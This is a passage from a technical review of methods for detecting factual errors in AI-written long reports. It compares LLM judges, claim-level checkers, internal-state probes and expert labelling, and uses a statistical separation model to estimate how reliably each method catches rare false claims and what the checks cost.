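| None | 60.7% | 12.4 | 5% |
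| Passages for a different question | 76.1% | 20.9 | 4% |
| The true passages | 92.3% | 7.5 | 11% |

With the wrong passages, the judge flagged more of the text, and some of the extra text it flagged happened to contain errors. The wrong passages therefore appear to help if only the errors found are counted.

The recall figures also depend on how one matches complaints to errors. For this table, a small language model decided whether a complaint identified a marked error. Under a stricter rule based on quoted words, applied to a larger sample, the judge's recall was 95% without the source and 92% with it, because the judge quoted so much of each answer when it lacked the source. The fall in false complaints is therefore better evidence that the source helps than the rise in recall.

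Even with the true passages, the judge is a poor detector because it makes an average of 7.5 false complaints per clean answer. If the number of complaints varies at random around its average, almost every clean answer gets at least one. Counting complaints hardly helps, since flagging answers with 13 or more would flag 4% of clean answers and 8% of those with one false claim. An editor who read the complaints one by one would find about eight wrong ones for each right one.

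In later runs, Kumar and colleagues numbered the sentences of the source and required a citation for each complaint. This reduced false complaints from 3.36 to 2.88 per clean answer and lowered recall by half a point. In an answer with one false claim, about a quarter of the complaints would then be right, but 94% of clean answers would still get at least one false complaint.

Adding two, five or ten irrelevant documents to the true passages lowered recall by 2 to 5 points, which was less harmful than supplying a wrong source. When the judge saw only the three sentences nearest to each claim, which together made up 11% of the source, it found 90.8% of the errors, compared with 92.7% for the full source. It made slightly more false complaints (3.73 against 3.36 per clean answer). When it saw the source without those sentences, its false complaints nearly tripled. A checker that retrieves a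 few passages for each claim therefore loses little accuracy, provided it retrieves the right ones.

Long documents may be harder for a judge to use than a collection of irrelevant short ones. On a set of long-document summaries, giving the judge the document raised its balanced accuracy only from 68.9% to 70.0%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of false items flagged and the share of true items passed, so guessing gives 50%.

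Using a stronger model as the judge did not make up for the lack of the source document. On 1,100 human-labeled claims, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 had balanced accuracies between 56.5% and 58.7% without the document, and between 77.5% and 79.5% with it.

A correct example also cannot replace the source when many different responses would be acceptable. On news summaries, the judge wrongly flagged 31% of correct sentences when it had the article, and 70% when it also had a correct summary written by a person. A true sentence can look unsupported because the other summary leaves that fact out. Two good deep-research reports on one question will also select different facts. On questions with one correct answer, however, the reference answer worked better than the source material.

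The same study directly compares a language-model judge, which assesses the whole answer, with a claim-level check, which links each claim to sentences in the source and uses a small entailment model to decide whether the claim follows from them. The claim-level check found 92.7% of the marked errors, against 91.5% for the language-model judge, with a quarter fewer false alarms. On news summaries, which paraphrase their source more freely, the claim-level check's balanced accuracy was only 52.2%.

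### Errors that closely resemble the truth

How well a checker separates false claims from true ones depends on the error as well as the checker. Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, altered real legal citations in three ways: replacing the cited case with an unrelated one, replacing it with another case cited nearby, or keeping the case but changing the page number. Each model read the citing paragraph and the text of the cited page, or the whole case if the citation gave no page, and decided whether the source supported the claim.

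The table shows results for three of the 14 configurations on court opinions. The separations are calculated with the normal model from the shares of altered and valid citations that were flagged.

| Model | Wrong pages flagged | Valid citations flagged | Separation, unrelated case | Separation, nearby case | Separation, wrong page |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 with reasoning | 59.8% | 13.1% | 4.0 | 2.4 | 1.4 |
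| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.3% | 11.0% | 4.0 | 2.4 | 1.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36.5% | 4.1% | 4.1 | 2.6 | 1.4 |

Claude Opus 4.6 separates wrong pages from correct ones as well as the other two do. It finds far fewer wrong pages because it flags fewer citations of every kind.

The differences between columns matter more for long responses. In a report with 200 claims, the smallest-p rule requires a score of 3.48. A false claim with a separation of 4 exceeds that about 70% of the time, and one with a separation of 1.4 about 2% of the time. The same checker would therefore usually catch a citation to an unrelated case but almost never a wrong page number. This fits Li and Fithian's model of signals that vary in strength.

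The calculated separations are approximate. Three legal analysts agreed with 88% of the intended labels in a sample from the court opinions, so some of the altered citations may still support their claims. The separations for unrelated cases are calculated from the few that the models missed. Verma also told the models to check that the cited page itself supported the claim. This raised recall on wrong pages by 10 to 28 points in court opinions, but the models also flagged more valid citations.

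### Facts that the response leaves out

A check of stated claims cannot detect an omission, because the missing fact is not among the claims being checked. When Wanner and colleagues removed the key fact instead of falsifying it, factual precision stayed at 83.6% for open-ended queries and rose only from 82.6% to 82.8% for single-answer ones. The any-error verdict on vital claims improved for open-ended answers, as the share with an unsupported vital claim fell from 52.7% to 45.5%. This happened because the shorter answers contained fewer vital claims.

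The omission did show up when the list of facts came from the source documents. For single-answer queries, the share of vital facts that the response contained fell from 52.4% to 27.5%.

In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested whether a judge that reads the whole text can notice a gap, using clinical notes written from recorded consultations. They built 500 pairs of notes, one flawed and one clean. In 298 pairs the flawed copy lacked a fact from the consultation, and in the other 202 it had an added or altered fact. Eight versions of a judge read the transcript and the notes. The versions differed in whether the judge had to look for missing information, whether it gave a yes/no verdict or a score from 0 to 10, and whether it answered once or eight times.

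The judges rated the flawed note below its clean copy in 79% to 94% of pairs when facts had been added or altered, but in only 50% to 63% when information had been omitted. These figures count ties as half, and guessing would give 50%. Without the clean copy for comparison, the best of the scoring designs flagged 8.3% of the notes with omissions and 6.5% of the clean ones. When a judge that gave one yes/no verdict was asked to look for missing information, it flagged 40.3% of the notes with omissions, up from 9.6%, but also 31.8% of the clean ones, up from 8.9%.

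The results for added and altered facts also support keeping graded scores. In all four matched comparisons, the judge ranked more pairs correctly when it gave a score than when it gave a yes/no verdict. The largest gain was from 79.2% to 89.5%.

Fox and colleagues improved the detection of omissions by reversing the usual claim-level check. Their pipeline lists the facts in the transcript and checks whether the note contains each one. It flagged 24.6% of notes with omissions and 2.7% of clean notes. A single prompt that told the model to follow the same steps flagged 36.9% of notes with omissions and 6.2% of clean notes. Even the single prompt missed more than 60% of the omissions, and both methods failed when the fact missing from one section appeared under another heading.

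The main judges in this experiment ran with reasoning switched off, so their results may understate what current models can do. A Gemini judge that did reason, but had no list of facts, flagged 19% to 21% of notes with omissions and at most 3.6% of clean ones. It still ranked 96% of pairs correctly when the flaw was an added or altered fact, compared with 68% when it was an omission.

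## Claim checkers measured against human labels

Most checkers tested against human labels have a separation below the 2.1 needed to detect two false claims in 200. The best ones, which run many searches for each claim, are at or slightly above that level, though one estimate is near 3, where the methods for sparse errors start to work well. But these figures come from tests with far more errors than a good report contains, and the human labels are often wrong.

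### Converting AUC to separation

Researchers often summarise a checker by its AUC (the same measure as AUROC). In the normal model, the difference between the scores of a random false claim and a random true one is also normally distributed, with a mean of δ and a standard deviation of √2. The AUC is the chance that this difference is positive, which is Φ(δ/√2), where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable is below x. Solving for the separation gives

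**δ = √2 × Φ⁻¹(AUC)**

An AUC of 0.90 corresponds to a separation of 1.8. The table converts the separations needed for two false claims in 200.

| Task | Separation | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Detection boundary | 2.1 | 0.93 |
| Catching half of such reports with the smallest-p rule | 2.9 | 0.98 |
| Finding a useful share of the false claims | 3.0 | 0.98 |
| Flagging exactly the false claims | 4.4 | 0.999 |

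The conversion depends on the normal model, and AUC alone can be very misleading about rare errors. Suppose one checker scores 80% of false claims higher than any true claim, and scores the other 20% just like true claims. Another scores 10% of true claims higher than any false claim, and ranks everything else correctly. Both have an AUC of 0.90. If each report has two false claims among 200, the smallest-p rule would catch 96% of reports with the first checker. With the second, it would do no better than chance, because about 20 true claims would always score higher than the false ones.

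Recall (the share of false claims flagged) at a very low false-alarm rate is therefore the more useful measure. For a report with 200 claims, the smallest-p rule allows a false-alarm rate of 0.025% per claim. Measuring recall at that rate requires thousands of true claims, because even 4,000 would produce only one false alarm on average.

### Five checkers on 14 datasets

Godbole and Jia (2025), in *Verify with Caution*, tested five checkers on LLM-AggreFact, a collection of 11 datasets in which people had judged whether a document supported a claim. They split one dataset into its four parts, for a total of 14 datasets. In most of these, a claim is a single sentence from a summary or an answer. The checkers receive the document, so the test doesn't measure how well they find evidence.

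The two best checkers were GPT-4-turbo and Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, a much smaller model trained for this task. When a checker gives only verdicts, its separation can still be calculated under the normal model as Φ⁻¹(share of false claims flagged) + Φ⁻¹(share of true claims passed). The table shows the separations calculated from the published error rates, with unsupported claims treated as false.

| Dataset | GPT-4-turbo: errors missed | False alarms | Separation | MiniCheck-7B: errors missed | False alarms | Separation |
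|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reveal | 16.1% | 7.5% | 2.4 | 15.0% | 6.0% | 2.6 |
| LFQA | 27.2% | 6.9% | 2.1 | 21.4% | 8.2% | 2.2 |
| TofuEval-MediaSum | 59.3% | 3.7% | 1.6 | 47.5% | 8.4% | 1.4 |
| ExpertQA | 46.9% | 31.5% | 0.6 | 33.2% | 46.8% | 0.5 |
| Average of all 14 | 34.1% | 12.1% | 1.7 | 30.6% | 16.0% | 1.7 |

Neither checker reaches a separation of 3 on any dataset. At GPT-4-turbo's average rates, a report with 200 claims, two of them false, would get about 24 false flags and 1.3 correct ones.

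Balanced accuracy, the measure that LLM-AggreFact's leaderboard uses, doesn't distinguish missed errors from false alarms. On ExpertQA, GPT-4-turbo and MiniCheck-7B have nearly the same balanced accuracy (60.8% and 60.0%), but GPT-4-turbo misses more errors and MiniCheck-7B raises more false alarms. On five of the 14 datasets, fewer than half of the claims flagged by at least one of these checkers were flagged by both, so an editor's list of suspect claims would depend heavily on the choice of checker.

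Both checkers date from 2024, but newer general models may not do much better at this task. Kumar and colleagues gave three later judges, including Claude Opus 4.8, human-labelled claims with their source documents, and none exceeded a balanced accuracy of 79.5%. That corresponds to a separation of about 1.6 if the two kinds of mistake are equally common. Verma found separations of about 4 for citations to unrelated cases, which shows that the kind of error in the text can matter more than the checker.

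Godbole and Jia found that checkers rely heavily on wording shared between a claim and the document. In summaries and long answers, the checkers caught only about half of the unsupported claims that copied most of their word pairs from the document. They also often flagged true claims that were heavily paraphrased. A checker would therefore wrongly flag more true claims in a heavily paraphrased report than in a calibration set of close copies. Comparing each claim only with calibration claims that have similar word overlap would reduce this problem.

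### How claim errors affect response verdicts and rankings

Judging a whole text by whether it contains any error magnifies a checker's mistakes. In TofuEval-MediaSum, a set of dialogue summaries, human annotators found at least one unsupported sentence in 49.0% of the summaries written by one system. GPT-4-turbo found one in 19.2% of them, and MiniCheck-RoBERTa, a small checker, found one in 78.8%, although the two checkers have almost identical balanced accuracy on this dataset. Their estimates of the share of unsupported sentences were closer to the human figure in percentage points. The annotators marked 19.2% of sentences as unsupported, compared with 6.3% for GPT-4-turbo and 31.4% for MiniCheck-RoBERTa.

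A checker ranks systems more reliably than it estimates their error rates. On the datasets with at least six systems, GPT-4-turbo misjudged 26% of pairs of systems and MiniCheck-7B misjudged 20%. Each error was either a significant difference that the checker missed or one that the human labels did not show, so neither checker reversed a significant difference. On TofuEval-MediaSum, however, GPT-4-turbo reported significant differences for five of 15 pairs when the human labels showed none.

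Adjusting the cutoff can correct an estimated error rate. Godbole and Jia chose a cutoff that gave the right error rate for one system and applied it to the other five. For descriptions of businesses, the average mistake in the estimated error rate fell from 15.4 percentage points to 6.0. For news summaries, choosing the cutoff with the highest balanced accuracy increased the average mistake from 3.9 points to 14.8.

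They also tried correcting the estimates for the checker's known rates of missed errors and false alarms. When they measured those rates on the system with the fewest errors, the estimates for news summaries went from being off by an average of 4.5 points to 65.6 points, because that system had made too few errors to show what share of them the checker misses. Anyone who measures a checker on reports from a very accurate model will have the same problem.

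### Probes of a model's internal states

A checker can also look for signs of error in a language model's internal states as the model writes. This requires no search and gives a score immediately. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to recognise invented names, dates, citations and similar details, which they call entities.

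For each token, a linear probe calculates a weighted sum of the numbers in one of the model's last layers and converts it into a probability. An entity's score is the highest probability among its tokens. A stronger version also trains LoRA adapters, which are small additions to the model's weights. The comparison methods included semantic entropy and the model's perplexity on its own text.

The table shows results for Llama 3.3 70B on LongFact prompts. The columns marked "calculated" use the normal model.

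| Method | AUC | Separation (calculated) | Recall at 10% false alarms | The same, calculated from AUC | Recall at 0.025% false alarms (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA probe | 0.905 | 1.9 | 72% | 72% | 5% |
| Linear probe | 0.867 | 1.6 | 65% | 61% | 3% |
| Semantic entropy | 0.714 | 0.8 | 39% | 31% | 0.4% |
| Perplexity | 0.706 | 0.8 | 30% | 30% | 0.3% |

At a 10% false-alarm rate, the normal model predicts the LoRA probe's recall almost exactly. For a 200-claim report, the smallest-p rule allows a false-alarm rate of only 0.025% per claim. If the model also holds at that rate, the probe would flag only one false claim in 20, and the rule would catch about 14% of reports with two false claims. Obeso and colleagues are the only researchers in this section to report recall at a fixed false-alarm rate, and they go no lower than 10%, 400 times the rate the rule allows.

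In another test, on short factual answers, the model stopped as soon as the probe's score for any token exceeded a cutoff. A cutoff low enough to reduce false answers meaningfully also stopped about half of the correct ones.

Claude 4 Sonnet labelled the entities using web search, and also counted an entity as hallucinated if it could not find enough information. A human annotator agreed with 84% of 50 labels. In a separate test, the labelling procedure caught 729 of 904 planted errors and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities. If labelling mistakes occurred at random at these rates, even a perfect detector of false entities would have an AUC of at most about 0.82 against the labels, yet the LoRA probe's is 0.905. The labels may be more accurate on ordinary answers than on planted errors, or the probe may have learned the labelling procedure's mistakes from its training labels,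 which were produced the same way. The AUC of 0.905 therefore measures how well the probe predicts the labels, which is not quite the same as how well it finds false entities.

Probes trained on one model also worked on text by other models, usually with an AUC within 0.04 of the original. But every probe did worse on text from larger models. If this pattern continues, better models' reports will contain fewer errors, but those errors will be harder to recognise.

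### Whether a model's word probabilities reveal errors

Perplexity and entropy worked somewhat better than chance on entities, but Qin, Zhou and colleagues (2025) found in *Learning Auxiliary Tasks Improves Reference-Free Hallucination Detection in Open-Domain Long-Form Generation* that these measures did not work reliably on whole claims. The researchers split Llama 3 8B's answers to 200 LongFact prompts into claims, used Google Search to label 2,394 as factual and 223 as hallucinated, and compared the hallucinated claims with an equal number of factual ones.

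Qin and colleagues tried averaging the probabilities of all the tokens in a claim and averaging only the lowest ones. They did the same with entropy, the spread of the model's probabilities over possible next tokens. None of these scores reliably distinguished correct claims from incorrect ones, even when computed only from tokens related to entities. They argue that the probabilities reflect the model's confidence in a claim's wording, not in its correctness. For example, a model may divide its probability between "was born in" and "came from" even when it puts nearly all of its probability on one place.

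The two studies disagree more than chance would explain, since an AUC of 0.71 would have been easy to see with 223 claims in each group. Different labels could explain part of the disagreement. Qin and colleagues counted only contradicted claims as hallucinated, while Obeso and colleagues also counted details that the search could not confirm. A model may be less sure of its words when it writes about obscure details, whether or not they are true.

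Training helped considerably. The table shows balanced accuracy on LongFact claims by Llama 3 8B, and the separation that accuracy implies if the cutoff maximizes it.

| Method | Balanced accuracy | Separation (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the model for the probability that the claim is true | 53.4% | 0.2 |
| Comparing the claim with 20 new answers | 69.1% | 1.0 |
| Using the model's probabilities for "True" and "False" | 69.9% | 1.0 |
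| Trained probe | 74.4% | 1.3 |
| Fine-tuned model | 76.1% | 1.4 |
| Fine-tuned model with explanations and a question-answering task | 79.6% | 1.7 |

The last method reached 83.8% with Llama 3.1 70B, a separation of almost 2.0. The test set for the smaller model had only about 270 claims, so differences of three or four points between methods could be due to chance.

It is less clear how well probes work on new kinds of text. Qin and colleagues' probe had a balanced accuracy of 71.1% on biographies when trained on LongFact, and 77.0% when trained on biographies. Obeso and colleagues' probes did as well on medical questions as on LongFact, although the training data contained no answers to those questions. An earlier study of text based on supplied sources, CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues' *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?*, found that probes transferred poorly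 from one task to another. The probes also transferred poorly from errors people had planted to errors the model had made itself, so results from experiments that use only planted errors may not apply to a model's own errors.

### How reliable the human labels are

Experts judged claims in deep-research reports poorly, even in their own specialities. For *DeepFact*, specialists with PhD-level training checked claims in reports that answered their own research questions. A quarter of the claims were hidden tests with known answers. Most of these were sentences from real reports that the researchers had made false, for example by reversing cause and effect. The rest were narrow claims that the researchers had confirmed against a cited source.

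Working alone, the experts judged 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly. Calling every claim false would have scored 84%, because 120 of the 143 hidden claims in the test set were false. The experts must therefore have accepted many false claims. If they were scored only on whether they correctly called each claim supported or unsupported, they caught between 53% and 73% of the planted errors, depending on how many true claims they judged correctly.

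Experts were more accurate when they reviewed an AI checker's evidence than when they started from scratch. Whenever the checker's verdict differed from the existing label, the checker had to give its reasons, and the expert decided which case was stronger. After three rounds with increasingly capable checkers, the labels were right for 90.9% of the hidden claims.

In the first round, when the checker was right and the experts had been wrong, the experts adopted its answer four-fifths of the time. When they had been right and the checker wrong, they kept their own answer at a similar rate. Both had been wrong on 11.2% of the hidden claims, and the experts never corrected those labels. This method can therefore remove mistakes that only the expert or only the checker makes, but not mistakes they share.

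Even a small share of wrong labels can ruin a calibration set. Suppose 1% of the claims in a supposedly true calibration set are false, and 1% of the claims in a report are also false. The report then looks like the calibration set, so the smallest-p rule has only a 5% chance of raising an alarm, however good the checker is. With perfect labels and a separation of 3, the chance would be 55%.

Better labels take a lot of expert time. Building the 944-claim benchmark took over 400 expert-hours, including the review rounds, or about 25 minutes per claim. At that rate, labeling the 3,999 calibration claims that the smallest-p rule requires for a 200-claim report would take about 1,700 hours. Claims in ordinary text should be quicker to verify, but they might not resemble the claims in a research report.

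Wrong labels can also make checkers look better or worse than they are. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that label noise reduced the performance of detectors on answers based on retrieved documents. On these answers, a general-purpose language model used as a judge was competitive with specialised detectors, but all of them still needed much improvement.

### Checkers for deep-research reports

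*DeepFact* also tested checkers on the 621 claims in its test set, using the reviewed labels. Its own checker, DeepFact-Eval, reads the whole report for context, searches for relevant documents, and asks detailed questions about each one. It repeats this until it has enough evidence or uses up its budget. GPT-Researcher is a general research agent that the paper adapted for checking.

The error rates in the table are approximate, calculated from the published precision, recall and accuracy. The checkers used GPT-4.1 unless the table gives another model.

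| Checker | Unsupported claims flagged | Supported claims flagged | Separation | Cost per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriScore | 77% | 63% | 0.4 | negligible |
| SAFE | 80% | 59% | 0.6 | negligible |
| GPT-Researcher | 22% | 1% | 1.5 | $0.18 |
| DeepFact-Eval | 76% | 12% | 1.9 | $1.16 |
| DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 | 80% | 8% | 2.2 | not given |

VeriScore and SAFE, which compare claims with short search results, flagged most of the true claims as well as most of the false ones. A single sentence on the web seldom confirms a technical claim from a research report, and these checkers tend to label a claim unsupported when they find no confirmation. GPT-Researcher made the opposite mistake and accepted sources as support when they were only on the same topic.

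DeepFact-Eval's separation may be higher than 2.2, because some of its apparent mistakes were probably mistakes in the labels. On two older benchmarks, SciFact and Factcheck-Bench, its accuracy against the original labels was 84.6% and 82.0%. After reviewing the claims on which the checker and the labels disagreed, the researchers estimated its accuracy at 94.7% and 93.0%. If its mistakes were evenly divided between true and false claims, these higher figures would correspond to a separation of about 3. But reviewing only the disagreements could raise the measured accuracy and not lower it, because any claim that both the checker and the label got wrong still counts as correct.

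The next table applies these separations to a report with 200 claims, assuming independent scores and a 5% false-alarm rate. A separation of 1.7 is the average for the two best checkers on LLM-AggreFact, 2.2 is the value for DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5, and 3.0 is the optimistic estimate.

| Separation | False claims | Power of the average | Power of the smallest-p rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 | 2 | 8% | 12% |
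| 2.2 | 2 | 9% | 23% |
| 3.0 | 2 | 11% | 55% |
| 1.7 | 10 | 33% | 35% |
| 2.2 | 10 | 46% | 67% |
| 3.0 | 10 | 68% | 98% |

The smallest-p rule is useful at a separation of 2.2 when a report contains ten false claims, which is near the low end of what Wang and colleagues found in deep-research reports in 2025. At the same separation, it would miss about three-quarters of reports with two false claims, but improving the checker's separation to 3.0 would more than double the rule's power.

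### Errors before the checking begins

All these figures measure how well a checker judges the claims it receives. The checker misses some other errors because the program that splits a response into claims may skip a claim or remove the context needed to recognise the error.

When a report has more than one false claim, skipping a few claims makes it only slightly harder to detect that something is wrong. If the splitter misses one claim in ten at random, at least one of two false claims still reaches the checker 99% of the time. Both reach it only 81% of the time, so skipped claims make it harder to find every false claim. When a report has just one false claim, the splitter will miss it a tenth of the time, and the report will then pass however good the checker is.

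Lost context can do more damage, because it makes true claims look false. Suppose a report discusses two trials and says "the second trial found no benefit". If the splitter writes only "the trial found no benefit", the checker may compare the claim with the first trial and find a clear contradiction. If this happened to 1% of true claims, a 200-claim report would have about two true claims that look extremely suspicious. A calibration set that went through the same splitter would contain such claims too, so no claim with a similar score could get a p-value much below 0.01, which is 40 times the cutoff for the smallest-p rule.

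A text can also make a false claim by connecting two true ones. If a company's profits fell in February and it changed its chief executive in March, a text that blames the fall on the change is wrong, although both events happened. A checker that tests each fact separately would pass both. DoveScore, the method presented by Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025) in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, accounts for the relations between facts, and it outperformed existing fine-grained methods by more than 8%. Obeso and colleagues acknowledge that their probes can also miss false relations, since a claim that falsely relates two real people contains no invented entity to detect.

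*DeepFact* checks whole sentences in the context of the full report, which avoids errors from splitting sentences into smaller claims. If any part of a sentence is unsupported, the whole sentence counts as unsupported. An editor then has to find the mistake within the sentence, but that is much less work than finding the sentence.

Checkers may miss more errors when they judge several sentences as a single claim. In AggreFact-CNN, one of the datasets that Godbole and Jia used, each claim is a whole news summary, averaging 3.2 sentences. GPT-4-turbo missed 71% of the unsupported summaries in that dataset, but only 35% of the unsupported sentences in RAGTruth's summaries from the same news collection. Different systems wrote the two sets of summaries, so claim length is only one possible reason for the gap.

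Splitting the evidence can also cause false alarms. Some checkers can read only a short passage at a time, so they divide a long document into pieces and accept a claim if any one piece supports it. No single piece fully supports a true claim that combines facts from distant parts of the document, so the checker may reject it. When Godbole and Jia ran MiniCheck-7B this way with 500-token pieces, its average false-alarm rate rose from 16.0% to 20.5%. On WiCE, a dataset of claims from Wikipedia, it rose from 15.7% to 35.7%.

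### What a better check costs

At $1.16 per claim, DeepFact-Eval would cost about $232 for a report with 200 claims. Checking related claims together reduces the cost because the checker can reuse evidence. Groups of ten cut it to $0.21 per claim, or $42 per report, but accuracy fell from 83.4% to 76.3%.

Nearly all of that modest drop in accuracy came from unsupported claims that the checker missed. The share of supported claims it passed hardly changed, but it missed about 24% of unsupported claims when it checked claims one at a time, 38% in groups of five and 44% in groups of ten. Checking claims in larger groups is more like judging the whole response, and errors became easier to overlook.

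Using a cheap checker to decide which claims need an expensive check may save money more effectively than checking all claims in groups. In the normal model, a probe with an AUC of 0.905 can pass on 90% of the false claims and 28% of the true ones. For a report with two false claims in 200, it would send about 58 claims to DeepFact-Eval, costing $67. If the two checkers' mistakes were independent, the combination would miss about 32% of the false claims. Checking all 200 claims in groups of five would cost $60 and miss 38%.

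Qin and colleagues tested a similar arrangement, in which their fine-tuned model sent uncertain claims to an external tool. Balanced accuracy rose from 79.6% to 85.0%, but they assumed the tool was always right. The gain would be smaller with a real tool, which would never check the false claims that the fine-tuned model accepted with confidence.
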